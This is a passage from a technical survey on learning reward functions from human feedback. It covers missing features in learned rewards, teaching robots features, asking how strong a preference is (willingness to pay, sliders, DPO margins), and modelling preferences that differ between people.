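In a separate feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the reward model, and the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The reward model had put too much weight on the spoon's distance from the mouth, and some weight on a joint angle and on parts of the robot's action that had no bearing on the true reward. The missing information was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task, since a robot that also couldn't observe the food, but was trained with the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time.

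In the scratching task, the model lacked a feature that it could in principle have computed from its inputs. The network received the force, the point of contact and the previous point of contact, which together determine whether the robot has scratched. But it did not learn to compute this feature from the comparisons, and neither more comparisons nor a larger network made the learned reward work. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input that indicated a successful scratch.

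Better-chosen comparisons can reduce the problem when the inputs include the relevant information. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks with misleading correlations. In some of them, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The water becomes still when a successful agent stops at the goal, so a learner may reward still water instead of reaching the goal.

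The method picks the trajectory whose place in a ranking would be most informative, finds that place with a few comparisons, and infers how the trajectory compares with all the others. With the same number of comparisons, it achieved a higher average return than standard training in all six tasks. In a task with lava to avoid, its average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard training. The difference arose mainly because fewer of its five runs ended up rewarding the wrong goal. The statistical evidence is weak because there were so few runs, and the simulated answers contained little noise.

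### Teaching a feature by guiding the robot

Another remedy is to ask for a kind of input that concerns only the missing feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, have a person show a robot arm where a feature is strong and where it is weak. The method, FERL for short, works as follows:

1. The robot performs a task using its current features and weights, and the person pushes the arm to correct it.
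2. The robot estimates how well its listed features can explain the push.
3. If they explain it poorly, the robot asks for several feature traces. For each trace, the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak.
4. A small neural network learns the feature from the traces.
5. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, uses the original push to update that weight, and plans its movement again.

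For the second step, Bobu and colleagues (2022) compare the person's push with the most efficient push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. If the person used much more effort than necessary, they were probably trying to change something else.

To teach a robot not to carry coffee over a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. Every position on a trace should have a higher feature value than the positions after it. The network learns from pairs of positions through the Bradley–Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards. Training also encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. In the robot experiments, an average trace had 39 positions, which make 741 ordered pairs. These pairs overlap heavily and carry much less information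 than 741 separate answers, but the person supplies them all in one movement.

An expert taught six features to a real robot arm. Four traces were enough for simple features, such as distance to the table, but a feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more. Causal confusion appeared here too, as a network that received both positions and orientations learned accidental correlations between them. The main results therefore come from networks that received only one or the other.

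The team compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a reward from demonstrations of the whole task. In each of three tasks, one relevant feature was missing from the list. The neural network received the listed features and the raw positions of the robot's joints and the objects. It learned from up to ten demonstrations, while FERL used up to ten traces and the correction. The demonstrations were longer than the traces, averaging 61 positions.

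Bobu and colleagues found that FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. Its error kept falling with more traces, whereas the neural reward's error showed no such trend. Movements planned with FERL's reward were also better. The neural reward would evidently need more than ten demonstrations to match FERL's with ten traces, but the experiment doesn't show how many more.

Twelve non-experts then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Rewards built from their features and an expert's corrections still beat the neural reward, even though the neural reward was trained on expert demonstrations from the real arm. But the researchers had told participants which features to teach. Someone who corrects a robot at home has to work out which feature is missing, and may not be able to, just as a carsick passenger may not know that jolts are the cause.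 The paper also acknowledges that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to teach this way.

The 2022 article tests a harder case, in which the robot starts with no features. For rewards that depended on one, two or three features, an expert gave FERL up to ten traces per feature, plus one, two or three demonstrations respectively. The neural reward received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. At these maximums, FERL used 10% more inputs than the neural reward, but its inputs contained about 42% fewer recorded positions because traces are short.

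FERL's reward was more accurate in most cases, but with only one feature, both methods led to equally good behaviour. When non-experts taught the features, FERL had no reliable advantage, apparently because errors in several taught features cancelled the benefit. The simulator's awkward controls may be partly responsible.

### Features that people forget to teach

A listed feature can also go untaught. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may move it past a laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or just weren't paying attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature i its own reliability βᵢ as well as its weight θᵢ:

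P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ Φᵢ)

If βᵢ is near zero, the demonstrations are equally probable whatever the value of θᵢ, so more demonstrations given with the same inattention would not help.

In one method, a robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It judges how much variation is a lot by comparison with simulated robots that either pursue or ignore each feature, and a language model helps it focus on features that people are likely to care about. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, the method recovered the reward better than random queries or further unguided demonstrations did. It needs a list of candidate features, so it cannot discover one that nobody has thought of.

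A language model may be able to supply a missing feature. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, 2024) describes a method in which a language model proposes features that would explain a few demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning fits the features' weights, and the two steps repeat. The method can recognise that a feature is missing and define it without further human input. This weakens the case for asking people to teach features, at least those a language model can guess.

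### Learning the feature from comparisons

Researchers can enlarge the model and keep asking for plain comparisons instead of asking for a new kind of input. Katz and colleagues did this by adding a learned driving feature to four hand-written ones. For each driver, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, or about 600 parameters, on only 70 comparisons and used another 30 for validation. That is very little data for so many parameters, but the weights on the hand-written features started from good estimates, and the team trained the network from 40 random starting points and kept the five versions that did best in validation. The algorithm had also chosen the comparisons using only the hand-written features, so it had not targeted what those features missed.

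With the hand-written features, the best drives for nearly all 15 people looked almost identical. With the learned feature, the drives differed, and all were safe except the drive for the one person for whom predictions had not improved. Katz and colleagues did not ask people whether they preferred their personalised drives, so the evidence for better driving is weaker than the evidence for better predictions.

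One driver's feature also shows how the inputs limit what a network can learn. It gave high values to positions beside the other car, but gave equal values to positions in front of and behind it, because the network received only the distance between the cars. After the team added an input indicating whether the cars were moving apart lengthwise, the feature gave higher values to positions in front.

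Biyik and colleagues instead replaced the linear reward with a Gaussian process, a belief about a whole function rather than a list of weights. Before any answers, it treats the rewards of any set of examples as jointly following a bell curve, with correlations that depend on how similar the examples' features are. Leaving out a term that fixes the reward at one reference point, the correlation is

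exp(−c × distance²)

where c sets how quickly similarity fades. With c = 1, two examples 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.78, and two examples 2 apart have one of 0.02. When a person prefers B to A, the estimated reward therefore rises for examples like B and falls for examples like A, while distant ones hardly change. The reward can have peaks and valleys wherever the answers call for them. The exact belief is too hard to compute after an answer, so the method approximates it with another Gaussian process and then picks the next comparison by information gain.

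Ten people used this method to teach a robot a form of mini-golf. Each person assigned different scores to eight targets, and the robot learned a reward from two features, the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward is always highest at an extreme speed and angle, so it can't single out a target in the middle. Participants answered 15 comparisons for each method. The researchers tested predictions on five further comparisons per person, and participants rated each method's best shot on a nine-point scale.

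| Reward model and choice of comparisons | Prediction accuracy | Rating of the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, chosen by information gain | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, chosen at random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process, chosen by information gain | 74% | 6.9 |

The Gaussian process predicted better than the linear model only when the learner chose its questions well. The researchers had designed the task so that a linear reward in speed and angle would fail, which favored the Gaussian process. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually matched it.

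A linear reward could have handled the golf task with extra features, such as the distance to each target. The Gaussian process didn't need these because speed and angle already determine where the ball lands. It could not have made up for a missing feature that speed and angle don't determine, such as the colour of the ball. The method also becomes slow with many features, so designers can't simply give it every raw measurement.

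### Traces against comparisons

Both studies suggest that a more complex reward doesn't need richer answers. In one, 15 comparisons were enough to justify a nonlinear reward, and in the other, 70 were enough to train a useful extra feature. The remaining argument for feature traces is that they might achieve the same with less human effort, which none of these experiments tested.

| Human input | Reward model | Compared with |
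|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 traces and a correction | Linear, with one feature learned by a network | A neural reward learned from up to 10 demonstrations |
| 100 comparisons, including 30 for validation | Linear, with one feature learned by a network | Hand-written features alone |
| 15 comparisons | Gaussian process | A linear reward, and randomly chosen comparisons |

Results from ten traces can't be compared with results from 70 comparisons, because the robots, features and measures of success all differ. A fair test would have people teach the same missing feature to the same robot, some with traces and some with comparisons alone, and measure how well the robot behaved after both groups had spent the same amount of time.

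The closest existing test uses a different kind of targeted question. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows a person three trajectories and asks which two are most alike. A neural network learns to place similar trajectories close together, and its outputs serve as features for learning rewards. The paper tests this against training the network on the same number of preferences, from 100 to 1,000, then uses further comparisons to fit 20 new rewards on top of each network. Simulated people gave all the answers.

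In a simple grid world, similarity questions gave more accurate features than preferences did. In a simulated robot arm with 2,037 input numbers, 100 similarity questions were too few to be useful, but 1,000 led to better rewards than preferences did. Networks trained on preferences often did worse than networks with random, untrained features, probably because they had learned features that only happened to correlate with the preferences in the training data.

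The advantage at 1,000 questions supports targeted teaching when many people or tasks will share the features. One person's preferences reveal little about the features they ignore, but similarity questions can cover all of them. A car that serves a single passenger doesn't need the features that passenger ignores, so the advantage may not apply there. Comparing methods by number of questions also slightly favors similarity questions, since each requires watching three trajectories instead of two.

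In a study by Bobu and colleagues with ten people, features learned from 1,000 similarity answers were about twice as accurate as random ones and led to better predictions of each person's preferences. The gain was much smaller than in simulation, and the researchers did not test features learned from real people's preferences.

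## Asking how strong a preference is

A passenger who answers "B" may be almost indifferent between A and B, or may refuse ever to ride in a car that drives like A. Comparisons and rankings are ordinal answers, which give only an order. A cardinal answer also gives the size of the differences, as in "B is better than A by 2 and better than C by 1". From this answer we can also infer that C is better than A, without asking the passenger to compare them.

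A learner needs only the order of three drives to pick the best one. It also needs to know how large the differences are when an improvement in one place makes something worse in another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two chatbots. One corrects a dangerous medical error in a single response, an improvement worth 100 on some scale. The other improves the wording of two other responses, and each improvement is worth 0.2. If every win counts once, the second chatbot wins by two to one, although the first is better by 99.6 in total.

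Training constantly involves such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model on comparisons and tracked its loss on 100 test examples, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The strength of a preference also matters under risk. For example, whether a car should overtake when there is a small chance of a collision depends on how much worse a collision is than staying behind.

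### Why wins alone are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the language model its developer likes best if it learns only which of two responses to the same prompt is better. More comparisons do not help. The proof is short:

1. Take two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the medical prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the spelling prompt.
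2. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better. But one cares more about the medical prompt and prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the spelling prompt and prefers model 2.
3. Both developers give the same answer to every comparison, so the algorithm receives the same data and selects the same model for both.
4. Whichever model it selects, one of the developers prefers the other model.

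This is a worst-case claim about identification, so it does not establish how often counting wins selects the wrong model in practice. It assumes that developers never make mistakes, so the frequency of mistakes cannot reveal the size of a difference. It also assumes that each question concerns only one prompt. If the algorithm could ask which of the two improvements matters more, a single ordinal answer would distinguish the two developers. The theorem therefore shows that the usual question is insufficient, but not that people have to answer with numbers.

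### Strength from the frequency of choices

Defenders of comparisons can reply that reward models already use the Bradley–Terry formula to infer the strength of a preference from how often people make each choice. Whitfill and Slocum raise three objections.

The most important problem with inferring strength from choice frequencies is that they may reflect how obvious a difference is rather than how much it matters. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to a glaring mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as equally large. Even if the formula were exactly right, large differences would be hard to measure. With β = 1, a difference of 7 implies one mistake in about 1,100 answers and a difference of 9 implies one in about 8,100, so the learner would need thousands of answers to distinguish them.

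They also point out that real datasets usually contain only one answer about each pair, so they don't show how often people prefer one option to the other. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling answers about similar pairs, but the strength it infers then depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

The third objection is that the strengths people state do not follow the bell-like logistic curve that Bradley–Terry supposedly implies. This argument is weak because Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic curve only for the errors on a given pair and makes no assumption about how differences vary across pairs.

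Frequencies are even harder to interpret when they come from people who disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that two groups can choose an option equally often even though its advantage in average reward is larger in one group than in the other. They also cite a proof that the best response's average reward can exceed that of the response Bradley–Terry training favours by a factor that grows at least in proportion to β, which measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. More reliable people can therefore make the worst case worse, because they make too few mistakes to reveal much about how strong their preferences are.

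### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to get the better response rather than the worse one. Economists have long used this question, called willingness to pay, to measure how strongly people want something. Five labellers made more than 25,000 of these judgements on chatbot responses. They reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The payments were hypothetical, and for some of the data the labellers gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars.

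Money has an advantage over a rating scale because $5 is five times as much as $1, while a rating of 5 does not mean five times as good as a rating of 1. People differ in how freely they would spend, so the team divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation.

The training loss then changes from the Bradley–Terry loss to

(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − w)²

where w is the stated amount. If w is 5 and the model's difference is 3, training pushes the difference up. If the difference is 7, training pushes it down, which the Bradley–Terry loss would never do for a correctly ordered pair. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with amounts for every pair of responses, and if the amounts match the true differences, this method selects the best available model.

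The reward is still a single number for each response, and only the human's answer and the loss have changed. The argument therefore supports asking a richer question, but not using a larger model class.

The experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reward for a response comes from the language model's own probabilities, and is higher the more training has raised the probability of that response. Whitfill and Slocum compared ordinary DPO with a cardinal version that uses the squared loss.

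In the most direct test, labellers compared responses from two models that differed on only three prompts. They stated amounts to show how strong their preferences were, then chose the model they preferred overall. The cardinal method matched their overall choice in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO matched it in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so counting wins, as DPO does, usually gave the same result. The team had tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after promising results, which may exaggerate the cardinal method's advantage.

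They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the real judgements. The table shows how often each version ranked new pairs as the labellers did, and how often its responses beat GPT-4's on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, each counted once | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| New pairs, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
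| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. The cardinal version is no better at ranking pairs overall, but it does better on the pairs that matter more and worse on style. However, both versions are close to chance on new pairs, and the result depends heavily on how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. When training held the model less tightly, the cardinal version reached 65% and the other version 50%. When it held the model more tightly, both fell to 34%. Both also score very low on Arena-Hard.

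The advantage was clearer in a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the exact differences. The cardinal version achieved a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. This shows how much accurate preference strengths could help, but the simulation didn't test how accurately people can state them.

### When ignoring strength improves a ranking

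Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that a learner can rank items more accurately by throwing the strengths away. In their model, each answer is a positive or negative whole number. For example, +3 could mean "B, strongly" and −1 "A, slightly". We can write the answer as

Y = S × M

where S is the direction, +1 or −1, and M is the size. The probability of each direction depends on the true difference between the items, as in Bradley–Terry. The size does not. A passenger is just as likely to say "strongly" when the drives are almost equal as when one is far better, and just as likely to say it when choosing the wrong drive.

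Suppose two passengers answer "B, slightly" (+1 each) and one answers "A, strongly" (−3), but the word "strongly" carries no information. Adding the answers gives −1, so A wins even though two of the three passengers chose B.

More generally, let t be the average of S, which is the probability of choosing B minus the probability of choosing A. The signal-to-noise ratio, the squared average of an answer divided by its variance, is

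directions only: t² / (1 − t²)

directions and sizes: t² / (E(M²)/E(M)² − t²)

The fraction E(M²)/E(M)², where E means the average, is at least 1 and equals 1 only if the size never varies. Including the sizes therefore adds noise without adding signal. For the cautious passenger, who picks B 73% of the time, t is 0.46 and the ratio for directions alone is 0.27. If sizes of 1 and 3 are equally likely, the fraction is 1.25 and the ratio falls to 0.21. The learner then needs about 32% more answers to be equally sure of the order.

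Xu and colleagues show that, as answers accumulate, the error from counting only which item people prefer becomes negligible compared with the error from adding up how strongly they prefer it. This holds for two items and for longer lists. With few answers, adding up strengths can still do better in their simulations of two items.

The theorem applies to learners that add up the answers. Keeping the sizes harms these learners because they treat the sizes as informative when they are not. A learner that used the correct answer model would lose nothing by keeping them, because the probability of each size is the same for every candidate reward and so cancels when the learner updates its belief.

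Whether answers about strength are informative is an empirical question. Xu and colleagues motivate their model with basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of chatbot responses, in which large differences are rarer than small ones. But the same pattern would appear if the sizes of these differences tracked the true differences and most true differences were small. If the cautious passenger said "strongly" whenever they chose B and "slightly" whenever they chose A by mistake, the ratio would rise from 0.27 to 1.18, and the learner would need fewer than a quarter as many answers.

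The team also tested the idea on MovieLens, a collection of people's film ratings. For each pair of popular films, they took the difference between each person's two ratings and left out ties. They used 70% of these differences to decide which film was better, either by adding them up or by counting which film won more often. They then used the result to predict which film each of the other 30% favored. Over 100 random splits, counting wins predicted more accurately than adding up the differences, and the gap in accuracy was highly significant (t = 18.6).

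But the test counts wins, so it favours the method that also counts wins. If 60% of people slightly prefer one film and 40% strongly prefer the other, the test rewards choosing the first, even if the second has the higher average rating. Whitfill and Slocum's argument about trade-offs would favour the second. The MovieLens result therefore does not show that the size of a rating difference is meaningless.

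### Sliders for robots

In robotics, people have stated strength with a slider. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, assume that its position depends on the true difference:

position = (R(P) − R(Q)) / (α × largest possible difference)

P and Q are the two trajectories, and the slider position runs from −1 to 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how large a difference must be before the person pushes the slider all the way. The actual answer also includes random error and is rounded to the nearest step.

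A slider can make a question informative when a plain comparison would not be. The cautious, balanced and hurried candidates all prefer A to D, the earlier drive with a speed of 1 and a gap of 1, so a plain comparison could not distinguish them if passengers make no mistakes. With α = 1, a cautious passenger would move the slider only a third of the way towards A, because the difference is 0.5 and the largest difference between any two drives is 1.5. Balanced and hurried passengers would move it all the way.

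The team compared sliders with a coarser scale that offered only "P", "Q" and "about equal". In a driving simulation with ten features, they measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights, where 1 is a perfect match. After 20 queries chosen by information gain, the slider reached 0.86 and the coarser scale 0.77. With random queries, the slider reached 0.75 and the coarser scale 0.64.

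They then asked people to teach a robot how to serve a drink, with 18 participants in one study and 14 in another. After ten queries of each kind, the learner predicted new slider answers significantly better if it had learned from sliders. This test somewhat favours sliders, since it also uses slider answers. Participants' ratings of the robot's final behaviour did not differ significantly. Participants found the coarser scale slightly but consistently easier, and did not find the slider significantly more expressive.

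Real people also used the slider less precisely than the simulated users. In a pilot study, the standard deviation of their errors was about 0.35, whereas the simulation assumed 0.1. The slider moved in steps of 0.1, so a typical error was three or four steps. An answer on the slider's 21 positions can carry at most 4.4 bits, compared with 1.6 on the three-way scale, but noise took up much of the extra capacity. The reward was again a weighted sum of known features, so these experiments support sliders as an efficient way to learn a simple model.

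A learner can also collect graded answers but use only their order. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, had people rate robot behaviour in categories such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". At each training step, the method takes one trajectory from each category and adjusts the reward model to rank them in the right order. It makes no assumption about how much better "good" is than "neutral". In a study with people, it outperformed an earlier method that assigned each category a fixed range of rewards.

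### Ranking the comparisons

People can reveal how strong a preference is, without stating an amount, by comparing one difference with another. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show a person two pairs of trajectories and ask which pair is easier to tell apart. The person then picks the better trajectory in the easier pair only. The learner infers that this pair has the larger reward difference. If the passenger finds B and A easier to tell apart than B and C, the learner concludes that A is further below B than C is.

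The answer has four possible values, so it carries at most 2 bits, the same maximum as two separate comparisons of the same trajectories. But it gives information about strength and spares the person the harder choice. Experiments in *Comparing Comparisons* suggest that this can make learning faster and more user-friendly. But Whitfill and Slocum's objection to frequencies applies here too, because a spelling mistake may be easier to spot than a wrong medical dose, even though it matters less. Asking which improvement matters more would avoid this problem.

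Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rank comparisons without asking people anything extra. They use signals that may accompany a strong preference, such as a quick answer or agreement between several annotators. The method works as follows:

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means roughly the same thing within each group. For response times, each annotator forms a group, because some people are simply faster than others.
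2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the strongest signal to the weakest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a difference of zero at the bottom of the ranking.
4. Train the reward model to make this ranking probable under the Plackett–Luce formula, with the difference r(preferred) − r(rejected) in place of the reward.

Suppose the cautious passenger picks B over A in 1.2 seconds and B over C in 2.3 seconds. The ranking is "B over A", "B over C", zero. With the true differences of 1 and 0.5, this ranking has probability 0.51 × 0.62 = 0.32. A reward model that swapped the two differences would give it a lower probability, even though it predicted both choices correctly. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

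The method uses only the order of the signals, so it doesn't assume that a response that takes twice as long means a preference half as strong. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, the order of reward differences is still enough to recover a cardinal reward, up to its zero point and unit.

In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61–83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to predict choices equally well. The team then trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of chatbot responses. The table compares the signals on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

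| Signal of strength | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Response time | No useful signal |

The method matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs when it used agreement as the signal. But measuring agreement requires no extra answers only if several people have already judged each pair. A project that would otherwise collect one answer per pair would need about 2.8 times as many answers, since it would have 70% as many pairs and four answers for each. Agreement also measures how many people share a preference, which may differ from how strongly any of them holds it.

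Response times may have failed because annotators also had to explain their choices and fill in other fields, which could have hidden how long they took to decide. In Xing's simpler experiment with tilted bars, response times did carry information about the size of a difference. Stated strength had only two levels, and the method could learn from it only when a group contained both levels.

### Margins in the training loss

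A common way to use stated strength in language models is to add a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin m grows with the stated strength, for example from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". If the model's reward for the preferred answer is 1 higher than for the other, the loss is 0.31 without a margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1 and 2.13 with a margin of 3. Training therefore pushes the two rewards further apart when the preference is strong. Unlike the squared loss, this loss never penalizes the model for scoring the preferred answer too far above the other.

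*HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), considered two variants of this idea. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested margins on its successor dataset, HelpSteer3, and added a second number for each prompt. This number, the scale q, represents how noisy people's answers to that prompt are. Their loss is

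−log σ((r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m) / q)

Here stated strength does support a more complex model, although the added part describes the answers rather than the reward. Comparisons alone cannot separate either q or β from the size of the reward differences. Known margins can remove this ambiguity.

Suppose people compare three responses to one prompt and prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the first to the third. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, they add up as reward differences do, and q cannot be identified. If all three margins are 1, they do not add up, and q becomes identifiable. Khorasani and colleagues prove that margins failing to add up is the general condition for identifying q, provided that the learner knows the exact value inside σ for every comparison.

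In practice the learner has only labels, and most prompts in the data have only one pair of responses, so the team could not estimate a separate q for each prompt. They instead trained one small network to predict q from the prompt, limiting q to between 0.5 and 2. The predicted q may also reflect sources of error other than noisy answers.

The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of ordinary DPO. The comparison used an eight-billion-parameter language model, and a separate reward model judged the responses. SimPO is an existing method that adjusts for response length and does not use stated preference strength.

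| Training method | Wins on 400 prompts | Wins on 800 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| SimPO | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Margins, adjusted for length | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margins, adjusted for length, with learned q | 68.0% | 65.3% |

Margins alone helped the eight-billion-parameter model but made almost no difference to a one-billion-parameter model, which won 50.5% and 50.6% of the time. Even for the larger model, SimPO, which uses no strength labels, did about as well as length-adjusted margins. Adding the learned q produced the clearest improvement and also raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on another benchmark from 17.8% to 21.6%. But fitting q required training five additional language models, and the main results come from a single training run per method.

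## Modelling preferences that differ between people or situations

People can answer reliably and still disagree because they want different things. The noise scale that Khorasani and colleagues learned for each prompt instead attributes disagreement to unreliable answers. A mixture model allows for different preferences by using several reward functions, each of which accounts for an unknown share of the answers. The example of the cautious and hurried passengers showed that rankings of three drives can reveal a mixture when comparisons of the same drives can't. If two groups want exactly opposite things, comparisons can't reveal the mixture whatever the options are.

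### Opposite preferences cancel out

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this in a few lines. Suppose half of all users have weights θ and the other half have weights −θ. Each user answers one comparison, and nobody records who gave which answer. If x is the difference between the two options' features, the share of users who choose the first option is

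½ σ(θ · x) + ½ σ(−θ · x) = ½

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The result is the same for every pair of options and every θ. Users who are bitterly divided over the length of a chatbot's responses, users who are divided over its tone, and users who care about neither would all produce the same data, however many of them answered.

This worst case needs equal groups with exactly opposite weights. The cautious and hurried passengers both like speed and a large gap, so they are not exact opposites. They only looked like opposites because drives A, B and C trade one unit of speed for one unit of gap.

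Comparisons with drive D, which has a speed of 1 and a gap of 1, can in principle reveal this mixture. The mixed group prefers A to D 72.0% of the time and C to D 73.1% of the time. Under a single reward that fits the even splits between A, B and C, these two figures would be equal. But the learner would need about 26,000 answers to each of the two comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

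### What a third option adds

Suppose three chatbot responses differ only in formality, scored −1, 0 and 1. Half the users give formality a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2, and half give it a weight of −ln 9. For a user who likes formality, the exponentials of the three rewards are 1/9, 1 and 9, so this user prefers the most formal response to the middle one with probability 9/10. Across the group, every pairwise comparison splits evenly, but choices of the best of three are not evenly split among the responses.

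| Response chosen | Users who like formality | Users who dislike it | Mixed group | Indifferent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.1% | 89.0% | 45.1% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 1.1% | 45.1% | 33.3% |

The middle response is rarely anyone's favourite in the mixed group. About 25 answers would give the learner an 80% chance of distinguishing this group from indifferent users. The cautious and hurried passengers needed about 650 rankings because their preferences are much milder.

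A series expansion shows what comparisons miss. If two options differ by a small amount x in one feature, then

σ(θx) = 1/2 + θx/4 − (θx)³/48 + …

Averaged over users, this reveals the average of θ, the average of θ³ and so on, but never the average of θ², which the learner needs to calculate how much users differ. If three options have feature values of −x, 0 and x, the probability of choosing the middle one is

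1/3 − (θx)²/9 + …

and its average does reveal the average of θ².

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a general theorem of this kind, which the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. It assumes a linear reward over known features and one choice from each of infinitely many users. The data then identify the whole distribution of weights, without any assumption about the number of types, under four conditions:

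1. Each user chooses from at least three options.
2. The options' features can vary by small amounts in every direction around zero.
3. The options a user sees do not depend on that user's preferences.
4. Extreme weights are rare enough for the averages of the powers of θ to determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy this.

The theorem also assumes that people choose among three options by the Plackett–Luce formula. If people tend to pick a middle option as a compromise, the learner will underestimate how divided they are.

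### Linking answers to one person

A choice from three options helps because it links two comparisons to the same person. Someone who picks the middle response prefers it to both of the others, which few people with a strong preference in either direction would do. A learner can get similar information from pairwise comparisons if the data show which ones came from the same user.

Suppose each user in the formality example compares responses 0 and 1 twice. A user who is 90% reliable gives matching answers with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, whichever response they prefer. An indifferent user gives matching answers half the time. About 17 users, or 34 answers, would give the learner an 80% chance of telling the two groups apart.

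People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make even indifferent users look consistent. Asking two different questions avoids this. If users compare 0 with 1 and later −1 with 0, those with a weight of ln 9 or −ln 9 favour the same direction both times in 82% of cases, compared with 50% for indifferent users.

The impossibility proof therefore applies only to anonymous data with one comparison per user. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that enough varied comparisons identify a single user's weights. If p is the probability that the user prefers the first option, then θ · x = ln(p / (1 − p)), and with d features the learner can solve for θ from d suitably different comparisons. They argue that a realistic reward model has too many parameters for any user to answer enough questions. But features learned from other people, as in Barreto and colleagues' method, greatly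 reduce the number of weights left to estimate. If the learner already knows which types exist, it needs even fewer comparisons. In the formality example, one comparison of 0 with 1 assigns a new user to the right type 90% of the time.

### What disagreement can mean

An even split can also occur when people have no preference but the interface makes them choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse what it takes to distinguish this cause from random answers and from a lasting division between people. Each row below describes a case that would produce a 50–50 split in anonymous comparisons.

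| Cause | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers to the same question | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference at each moment, but it varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer one option and half always prefer the other | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Mixtures of all three are possible too. To measure the lasting part, Saravanan and colleagues count the two answers as +1 and −1, take each person's average answer, and define τ as the variance of these averages across people. They prove that

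P(two people disagree) − P(one person disagrees with their earlier answer) = τ / 2

In the formality example, the difference is 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32, so τ is 0.64. A direct calculation gives the same value, since a user who is 90% reliable has an average answer of 0.8 or −0.8, which squares to 0.64. Unlike the test with three options, the formula does not depend on Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce. It does require a person's two answers to be independent apart from their lasting preference, so remembered answers would still distort the learner's estimate.

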